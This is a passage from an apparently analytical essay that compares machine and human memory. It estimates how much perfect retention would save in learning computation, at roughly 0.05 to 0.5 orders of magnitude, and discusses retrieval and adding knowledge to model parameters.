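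Keeping everything makes records slower to search, and outdated or irrelevant passages can mislead a model that retrieves them. But a machine can date its records and rank them by usefulness, so it can get most of the benefits of forgetting without deleting anything.

### What a machine gains by remembering

A larger working memory and a larger permanent store add little to headroom, because current models already have both. Perfect retention could add more, since relearning uses computation as well as time. In the student example, it would save a factor of 1.5 to 3.2, or about 0.2 to 0.5 orders of magnitude.

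That range applies only to deliberate study of material that the student would otherwise have to review. People maintain many skills by using them. If a third of lifetime learning were study of this kind, perfect retention would add only 0.05 to 0.11 orders of magnitude.

A machine can already get part of that gain by looking facts up. To get the rest, it would have to add new knowledge to its parameters without damaging the old. If it did this by repeatedly training on its old data, it would be reviewing, as a student does, and would save no computation.
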